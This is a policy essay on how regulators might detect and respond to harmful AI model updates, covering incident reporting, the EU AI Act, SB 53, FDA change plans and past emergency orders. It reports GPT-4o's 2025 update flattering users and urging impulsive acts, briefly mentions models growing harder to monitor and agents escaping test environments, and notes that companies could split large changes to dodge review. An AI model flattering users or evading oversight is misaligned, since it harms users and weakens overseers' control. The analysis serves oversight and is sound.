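One proposal, first made in 2025, is a permanent system through which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a specific experience with it. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns, some of which lead to action. In one example, ChatGPT users submit transcripts with a note, and OpenAI returns to an earlier version if many transcripts show the newest model flattering people dangerously.

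An organization other than the developer could run a reporting system. A hospital, for example, could collect clinicians' reports about software that writes up appointments. If the software kept making mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and tell the developer. A government or charity could also run a system, as US health agencies do for vaccines. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

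An outside administrator has less reason to play down a fault, but it can't check the conversation or withdraw the model. Any open reporting system can attract organised campaigns. Some victims will never report because they do not recognise the harm; a man whose chatbot confirms his delusions, for example, may be delighted with it. The proposal lets relatives report, which would catch some of these cases.

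### Why each report needs a version number

Given enough reports, an analyst could use the disproportionality tests that drug regulators use, treating each version as a separate drug. Suppose that reports about one company's models look like this:

| | Dangerous advice on doses | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Version B | 12 | 388 |
| All other versions | 60 | 5,940 |

Dose advice makes up 3% of the reports on version B and 1% of the reports on other versions, so the proportional reporting ratio is 3. With 12 such reports and a chi-squared value of about 13, version B meets the usual criteria for a drug safety signal.

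Suppose the reporting form records only the model's name, which version B shares with its predecessor, version A. Version A accounts for 3,600 of the other reports, including 36 about doses. Together, the two versions have 48 dose reports out of 4,000, or 1.2%, compared with 24 out of 2,400, or 1%, among the remaining reports. The ratio drops to 1.2 and the signal disappears, although version B is as dangerous as before.

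Users can't supply the model version, so the software would have to attach it to each report automatically, along with the system prompt, tools and filters in use at the time. If someone complained elsewhere, such as in a letter to a regulator, the company could use a conversation number to look up the same details.

Even with accurate version numbers, a high ratio might not mean that the version is causing harm. If a company sends its most sensitive conversations to its most careful model, that model will attract more reports of serious harm. Drug researchers have the same problem when doctors give a new medicine mainly to their sickest patients. A chatbot company could easily make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning users to one of two versions on the same day, which would also cancel out the effect of publicity.

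AI companies have another advantage over drug regulators. They know how many conversations each version has handled, so they can calculate the harm rate per million conversations instead of comparing shares of reports.

### Three cases in 60 days or in 14 hours

How quickly a rare harm is detected depends mostly on the share of cases that somebody records. A hypothetical version that causes one serious harm per million conversations and handles five million conversations a day would cause five serious harms a day. The table shows the average time needed to collect three reports, the usual minimum for a drug safety signal.

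| Share of harms recorded | Time to three cases | Harms by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 days | 300 |
| 10% | 6 days | 30 |
| 100% | 14 hours | 3 |

The first row might represent voluntary reports from users. If the company replaces the version after 14 days, it will have caused 70 harms but, on average, less than one report. The chance of three or more reports is only about 3%. The last row represents automated analysis that catches every case. No real system does that, but one that caught a tenth of the cases would still find three within the version's lifetime.

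If the company releases a new version every 14 days without fixing the fault, the three reports that arrive by day 60 may concern three different versions. If the reports include version numbers, an analyst can see that the fault has persisted through several updates and probably affects the current version.

The comparison assumes that the harm is visible in the conversation. A company can see that its chatbot recommended ten times the right dose, but it usually can't see whether the user took it. Seeing the answer may be more useful to a regulator than seeing the injury, since the dangerous answer appears before any injury and even when a pharmacist prevents one. But if a chatbot gives sensible-looking advice that is wrong for one patient, only the patient or a doctor is likely to discover it.

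### False alarms, privacy and the company's records

Automated analysis of five million conversations a day will produce many false alarms. If the software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it raises about 5,000 false alarms a day alongside the five real cases. People would soon stop reading them all. A second, more careful model that filtered out 99% of the false alarms and kept the real cases would leave about 55 conversations, which a small team could check the same day.

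Repeated comparisons also produce false alarms. A regulator tracking 100 kinds of harm in 30 versions would run 3,000 tests. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 30 would produce one even if every version were equally safe. Someone with access to the conversations would then have to check each alarm.

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and many would object to a government reading what they wrote. Stein and colleagues suggest analysing anonymised data or asking users to donate their conversations. These protections can make rare harms harder to find. Clio discards groups that contain too few users, so that staff cannot identify anyone, and five similar cases a day among millions of conversations could fall below its threshold. People in the worst trouble may also be the least willing to donate their conversations.

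For most purposes, a regulator needs only the number of conversations each version handled and the number that contained each kind of harm. The FDA gets similar totals for drugs through Sentinel. The regulator would read individual conversations only when it had to confirm a signal.

The totals still depend on the company that produces them, which can lower its count by defining harm more narrowly or making its detector less sensitive. This can also happen by accident. If the company updates the detector in the same week as the model, an apparent improvement may come entirely from the detector, so the records should identify the detector's version too. A regulator could check the totals by having test users hold conversations that contain known faults and seeing whether the company's figures include them.

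In its autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office asked how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If they are, a company's records could become less informative even when it keeps every conversation.

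### Qualified alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also lets a panel of independent scientists warn the AI Office about a general-purpose model by issuing a *qualified alert*. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel. Like a drug signal, an alert doesn't require proof of harm. Under Article 90 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

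An alert from the scientific panel must name a contact at the company and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the AI Office can then request documents, evaluate the model and ask the company to take measures. The Commission may also classify the model as one with systemic risk.

An alert may require only modest evidence, but the procedure is fairly demanding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, at least 31 of the 60, to approve an alert. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the case. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it.

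The panel cannot access companies' records directly. To get them, the member leading the work must win the support of a third of the panel and ask the AI Office to request the information. The office also has up to two weeks to process that request. If it uses all the time allowed at both stages, they take four weeks, plus the time the panel needs to vote and the company needs to answer. Two 14-day versions could be released and replaced in that time. The panel could move faster with evidence that is already public, such as outside tests.

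No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work since October, including questions it contributed for OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions no alert. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents that must be published.

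In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers a year later. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was nobody to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

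## Which model updates must be reviewed before release

Monitoring can detect a fault only after users have encountered it. A review before release could prevent the harm, but companies update their models so often that somebody has to decide which updates to review.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, between 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

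Staff watched users' feedback and internal data over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

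| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

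None of these checks measured flattery, although OpenAI's published specification for its models already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on the update's good metrics despite a few testers' unease.

The user trial was a poor way to settle the question because people often like being agreed with. The same problem had affected training. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

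OpenAI then revised its process. It added tests for sycophancy, its term for this excessive agreeableness. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

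The company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This is a problem for any rule that requires review only for large updates, because the people who knew this update best misjudged its size.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must write a Model Report before they put a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the market. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's text, requires the report to describe the model's versions, give its system prompt and justify why its systemic risks are acceptable. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

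Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include further training, new tools or more computing time per answer, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A serious incident or a near miss can also count. When the company itself makes such a change, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before release, though it does not have to repeat earlier work that is still valid.

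This test depends on the safety argument, not the amount of engineering, so a one-line change to a system prompt could require a new assessment while a complete retraining might not. After GPT-4o, that seems right. But companies apply the test themselves, and it covers only systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four of these: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider others, such as risks to public mental health, when they draw up their own lists.

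The GPT-4o update came before the Code, which probably would not have required a new assessment anyway. OpenAI expected a subtle change in personality, so it had no obvious reason to think its safety case on weapons or cyberattacks no longer held.

The AI Office does not approve updates under the Code either. Measure 7.7 gives the company five business days after its internal sign-off to send the updated report. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report explaining why it is going ahead. If the two periods run one after the other, the full report could arrive four weeks after sign-off.

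In the Code, Samwald and colleagues say at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. A company that announces a change every 13 days could not finish a full evaluation of one change before the next was due, so it has a strong incentive to decide that most updates do not need a full evaluation.

A company must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools are unchanged since the last report, a more capable model will arrive within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". This deadline may seldom matter for models as short-lived as OpenAI's, because a model still in the API after six months may no longer be among the company's most capable. The AI Office probably learns more from the reports on new models than from the six-monthly updates.

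### The exemption for similar models

The third exception lets a company compare a model with one that it has already judged safe. This *safe reference model* must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment whose report the AI Office has received. The company must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

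A new model then qualifies, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the model scores no higher than the reference on lightweight tests of relevant abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- no known difference in design, tendencies, tools or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

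Suppose the reference model solves 40% of a set of hacking problems and the new one solves 39%. If the other conditions hold, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly reports and from publishing a summary of its Model Report.

The exemption saves a lot of work on harmless updates. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* called the clause "pretty broad ranging". Its weak point is the word "known". In April 2025 OpenAI did not know that its new version flattered users more, because it had not measured flattery. Lightweight tests of ability would not have revealed the change either.

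If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped. A company could withdraw a short-lived model before that assessment was due.

### Substantial changes in California and under the AI Act

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change qualifies.

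This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but it lets cautious and careless companies set very different thresholds. The public can at least read the criteria, and the state can fine a large developer for not following its own framework. SB 53 does not give officials time to object, since a company can publish the report and release the model at the same time.

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Before selling one, the provider needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. A provider might write only that it will retrain the system every quarter, or it might also commit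 to withholding any version that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. This commitment would protect applicants much better, but it is unclear whether the Act requires it.

The question is theoretical for now, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. They also do not cover general-purpose models as such.

### Change plans for AI medical devices

American regulators have more experience of approving changes in advance. The maker of a medical device normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is cumbersome for makers who want to retrain their software regularly. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*,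 a company can then make those changes without a new application if they are consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes the company intends to make, an explanation of how it will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. Under the FDA's December 2024 edition, the company must set the pass marks beforehand and compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. If an update fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the update.

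One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the company retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. A version that passes can go straight to hospitals. But if the retrained software can also predict emergencies, the company needs a new authorisation to market the device for prediction, because the FDA never reviewed the evidence for that use.

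A company that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can ask a court to stop the company or seize the product. The guidance also includes a question about whether companies have criteria for returning to an earlier version. If a device's label must carry a unique identifier, each new version needs a new identifier, so a doctor reporting an injury could say which version was involved.

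At least one company has used such a plan to update a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the updated software, Fibresolve, had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and be confirmed to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

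Few companies have predetermined change control plans for their AI devices, but counts differ. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024* counted 28 among the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and the radiology review *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found another 22 in 2025. Those two counts add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek's study found for the whole period. Poor records may explain part of the difference, since the radiology review had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its summaries for 9 of 34 devices.

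The same review found that the public summaries left out continuous monitoring and the conditions that would trigger retraining. These studies count plans and check what the summaries contain, but they do not show whether patients are safer when a device has a plan.

### A chatbot update under such a plan

Suppose a regulator has authorised a chatbot together with a change plan. Under the plan, the company may refine the system prompt and retrain the model to adjust its tone, but it may not add tools that spend money. It must run 20,000 test conversations for each kind of fault, and the rate of each fault may be at most half a percentage point higher than in either the original or the previous version.

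The company retrains the model to sound warmer and gets these results:

| Fault | Original | Previous version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a user's false belief | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.7% | Fails |
| Recommends a wrong dose | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% | Passes |
| Responds badly to suicidal thoughts | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% | Passes |

The new version agrees with false beliefs 0.3 percentage points more often than the previous one, which is within the limit. But it does so 0.7 percentage points more often than the original, so the company cannot release it. After another round of training, the model agrees with false beliefs 3.2% of the time. The company gives it to 1% of users for three days, as the plan requires, and then releases it to everyone.

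A week later, automated monitoring shows that the share of conversations flagged for flattery has risen by 60%. Testing missed the fault because it appears only in long conversations, and the test conversations were short. Because the plan already requires a rollback within 24 hours if this share rises by more than 50%, the company doesn't have to decide during the emergency how much flattery is too much. It restores the previous version and informs the regulator.

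The plan does not cover purchases, so the company needs a new authorisation if it later wants its chatbot to order medicines, however well the model performs.

Such a plan would have stopped the GPT-4o update only if it had included a test for flattery. A regulator might well have asked for one, since comparing OpenAI's tests with the company's own specification would have shown that it was missing. But nobody can list every fault in advance, and a general chatbot can go wrong in far more ways than a device that reads lung scans. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, and it requires the device to keep its intended use. People use a chatbot for homework, legal advice and companionship, so it has no single intended use, and a regulator would have to begin with the uses where mistakes do the most harm.

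### Should regulators approve every update?

Drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could likewise keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe and effective. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

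The best argument for approval is how fast a faulty update can spread. Doctors prescribe a new drug to one patient at a time, so the first injuries can serve as a warning. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over two days to a product with 500 million weekly users, and although it responded quickly, most of them were exposed over a weekend. Some harms also can't be undone. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and a terrorist who has learned from a model how to make a weapon will still know how after a rollback. Approval would also put the burden of proof on the company, which has the data and the money for testing.

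The usual objection is that regulators could not approve updates fast enough. The FDA aims to review most new drugs in ten months and urgent ones in six, and both periods are longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's planned life in ChatGPT. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page that they assumed it would cover 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. If each announced 27 changes a year, as OpenAI did, a regulator would have to review 135 to 405 updates a year.

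Requiring approval would also delay repairs. The system prompt that OpenAI rewrote on the Sunday night was itself an update, and waiting for approval would have left people with the faulty version for longer. Planned improvements can also protect users. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 handled difficult conversations about suicide much better than earlier models did, and a ten-month review would have kept the earlier models in use.

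Reviewers can also miss faults. A study of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). These recalls are weak evidence against drug-style approval, because the FDA requires less evidence for most devices than for drugs. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for only 505 of 903 AI devices when the agency cleared them.

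The objection about speed is a good reason not to require approval for every model update, and drug law doesn't require it for every change. The regulation that lets drug companies strengthen warnings without waiting requires prior approval only for major changes to an approved drug or its manufacture. Companies notify the FDA of moderate changes and in some cases wait 30 days, and they list minor changes in an annual report. An AI law could sort updates the same way and let companies make rollbacks and urgent safety fixes immediately.

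The comparison is limited because a drug's active ingredient stays the same when its maker changes the packaging, whereas retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Even so, a regulator could require approval only for releases whose harm a rollback could not undo, such as those that make weights downloadable or make a model much better at designing weapons. A delay of several months may be justified for these releases. For a change of tone, an agreed plan with a rapid rollback offers most of the protection with much less delay.

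### Can small changes add up unnoticed?

Any system that sorts updates by importance can fail when several minor updates add up to a major change. Suppose a model helps with 1% of the dangerous requests in a fixed set of tests, and each update raises that rate by 10% of its current value. Each increase would look minor on its own. But OpenAI announced 14 smaller updates in the year to November 2026, and 14 such increases would bring the rate to about 3.8% (1.1¹⁴ ≈ 3.8).

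Whether a rule would catch this depends on which version the company has to use for comparison:

| Rule | Compared with | Could the 14 steps escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Code, reassessment before release | The safety case in the latest report | Yes, if the company looks only at the newest step |
| Code, six-monthly report | The model as last reported | For up to six months, in which the rate could nearly double |
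| Code, similar models | A safe reference model | Yes, if each version can become the next reference |
| SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | Yes, if the framework considers one step at a time |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The original conformity assessment | Less easily, unless the description of planned changes was vague |
| FDA change plan | The original and the latest version | No, if the plan includes a test for this fault |

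The Code leaves some doubt about the third row. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, but a model that qualified through the exemption may have skipped parts of it. The AI Office could remove this doubt by stating that such a model can't serve as a reference model.

In practice, some updates would lower the rate and partly offset the increases from others. But if a company keeps training its model on what users like, the errors may all go in the same direction, as they did with GPT-4o. A company could also deliberately split a large change into small ones.

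Comparing only neighbouring versions also makes a gradual rise hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester would need about 160,000 test requests for each version. Detecting the full rise from 1% to 3.8% would take fewer than 500. A company that compared each version only with the last might run thousands of tests on every update and never find the problem, while one small comparison with the original would reveal it.

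The original can't remain the standard forever, since later versions may gain abilities it lacked. US device law offers a sensible rule for when to replace it. When a company seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with an older one that has a change plan, the company must use the older device as the FDA authorised it, without the changes made under the plan. An updated version can become the new standard only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. To apply this rule to AI, developers would have to keep the last reviewed version available for testing, even after withdrawing it from public use.

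## What regulators can order before an AI investigation ends

If a company's tests miss a fault, people may keep getting hurt until somebody restricts the model. The European Commission can ask for a restriction once it has gathered evidence, and since August 2026 it has also been able to order one at the start of a case. Most American authorities have to persuade a judge first.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

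| Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to check compliance |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Test the model | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Request fixes, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
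| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Order interim measures | Urgency and a probable breach of the Act |

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The office may use its formal powers when these talks are not enough.

Before the office tests a model, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of access. It entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model and every level of access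 the company's own staff have. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing, so that the company cannot adjust the model to the tests.

The regulation sets no standard deadline for giving access or for finishing the tests. It also doesn't require the company to keep the tested version unchanged, although the Commission could presumably make this a condition of access. Without such a condition, the results could apply to a version the company has already replaced.

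The European Commission can then use the measures in *Article 93*. It can request steps to reduce a risk only if its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The text sets no such condition for the strongest measures, which are restriction, withdrawal and recall, though a court would still expect them to be proportionate. The company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

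If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it, but must first send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft had allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had asked for at least four weeks. At its recent pace, OpenAI would typically change its models once or twice during the reply period.

### Interim measures

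Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation avoids this wait. The Commission can order interim measures against a model's provider if it shows two things:

- the matter is urgent, because there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects;
- there is a *prima facie finding*, a first conclusion on the evidence so far, that the provider has broken the Act.

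The measures can include keeping the model off the market. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to confirm that it could also restrict models already in use. The final text doesn't confirm this, but it probably covers those models. The AI Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company that keeps its chatbot running is still supplying the model.

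Suppose outside testers find that a new model gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent, and the company's safety report shows it never tested for this. The danger is serious and urgent, and the missing test probably breaches the duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission could order the model off the market before completing its own evaluation.

Suppose a chatbot's advice on doses has injured 12 patients, even though its developer has met every duty in the Act. The danger is again serious and urgent, but the Commission cannot show a breach, because the rules on general-purpose models mostly concern documentation, copyright and systemic risks. A drug regulator could suspend a medicine in this position, since it needs only good reason to doubt the product's safety. This is probably the most important difference between the two systems.

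Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's news site. Until then, the Commission will struggle to find even a prima facie breach involving such a model.

### Doubts about the interim power

The regulation allows interim measures only "before opening proceedings" that could lead to a fine. If the Commission opened proceedings against a company in March and its model began causing a new kind of injury in April, a literal reading would rule out an interim order. Uuk called this limit arbitrary and asked for its removal, but the Commission kept it. The limit could matter soon if the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic over the agents that escaped from test environments.

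The Commission could still request a restriction under Article 93, which has no such limit, or argue that the April injuries came from a different breach, about which it had not yet opened proceedings. The limit's purpose is unclear, since regulators tend to learn of new dangers during investigations. In competition cases, the Commission orders interim measures after opening an investigation.

A more basic objection is that the power to order interim measures may not be valid. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act. The first lets it set detailed arrangements for evaluating models. The second, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, covers detailed arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, and the regulation's recitals don't either.

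CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act and the EU's general law on product checks allow such orders only against AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot), not against the models inside them. It asked the Commission to delete the clause. The Business Software Alliance, another industry group, argued more broadly in *EU* (2026) that the regulation should stay within the scope agreed by lawmakers, though its main concern was access to models. The clause was already in the draft, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported, and it remained despite these objections.

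The objection has some merit. In a 2014 case about a European job-search network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it have a model restricted or withdrawn, so Article 5(3) only specifies when it can do so. But Article 5(3) refers to orders, while Article 93 refers to requests, and it is hard to see a new power for the Commission as a procedural safeguard for companies.

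The same gap affects penalties. Article 101 lists the conduct that the Commission can fine, including refusing a measure requested under Article 93, but it doesn't list disobeying an interim order. Uuk also pointed out that the Act mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but doesn't specify when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. The Commission could reduce both risks by requesting the same restriction under Article 93 on the day it issues an interim order. If a court then struck down the order, the request would remain, and the Commission could fine the company for refusing it.

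The implementing regulation sets no maximum length or review date for interim measures and does not provide for a hearing. CCIA Europe objected to the lack of a hearing, but the AI Act partly fills this gap. According to a recital in Mishcon's *Article 94*, model providers should have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation where needed. Under that article, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

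"Promptly" still sets no specific deadline. The regulation also does not require the Commission to open full proceedings after imposing an interim measure, so a restriction could last for months without leading to a finding. The Commission could fix this without new legislation by writing an expiry date into each order.

### National restrictions on AI systems

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, according to Article 88 in an unofficial copy of the *EU AI Act*. National authorities can ask the Commission to act. They can also restrict AI systems themselves, although since the Digital Omnibus the AI Office usually supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model.

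The procedure is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk evaluates it. There is no deadline for this step.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority bans or restricts the system in its own country for the time being and informs the other member states.
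4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days.

If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the measure is unlawful, the Commission has six months to decide, or 60 days for prohibited practices, according to ai-act-law.eu. An authority can give the company a single day to correct the fault, because 15 working days is the maximum. The evaluation is more likely than the correction period to cause a long delay.

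When a company reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the authority has a separate deadline of seven days to take appropriate measures, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* sets out. Under Article 82, an authority can also require changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. The Commission lacks this power for general-purpose models. But the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so for now national authorities can act mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

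### Five urgent orders

Regulators have already restricted AI products at short notice, mostly under older laws on privacy, road safety, online content and competition.

| Order | What prompted it | Date of order | Days | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 | Service restored 28 April; €15 million fine in December 2024, which OpenAI contested |
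| California, Cruise | Robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 22 | Cruise never resumed driverless service; General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Release of the R1 model, 20 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 10 | No final decision seems to have appeared |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok | Sexualised images of real people, late December 2025 | 10 and 11 January 2026 | about 14 | Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, Indonesia on 1 February |
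| European Commission, WhatsApp | Rival assistants lost access, 15 January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 145 | Investigation continues |

Four of the five orders came within about three weeks. The final outcomes, where there were any, took far longer. Italy fined OpenAI almost 21 months after its order, and by then the company had replaced the models that ChatGPT used in March 2023.

A bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. It ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added a fuller privacy notice, a form people could use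 to object to training on their data, and an age check, and the service returned after four weeks.

The same authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what data it collected. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after announcing its questions, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the website reportedly still worked. A quick order can have limited effect if the company has no office or assets within the regulator's reach.

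**Cruise.** A human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended the company's driverless permits, finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Cruise updated the software in all 950 of its cars in November. The update did not end the suspension, because the DMV had suspended the permits, not a software version.

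Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. At that rate, each day's delay in stopping it would allow roughly 270,000 more. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the whole chatbot, although the fault lay in its image tool. X restricted the tool in mid-January under pressure from many governments at once, so the effect of the blocks alone is unclear. A block in Indonesia also only stops people there from using Grok, so users elsewhere can still alter an Indonesian woman's photograph.

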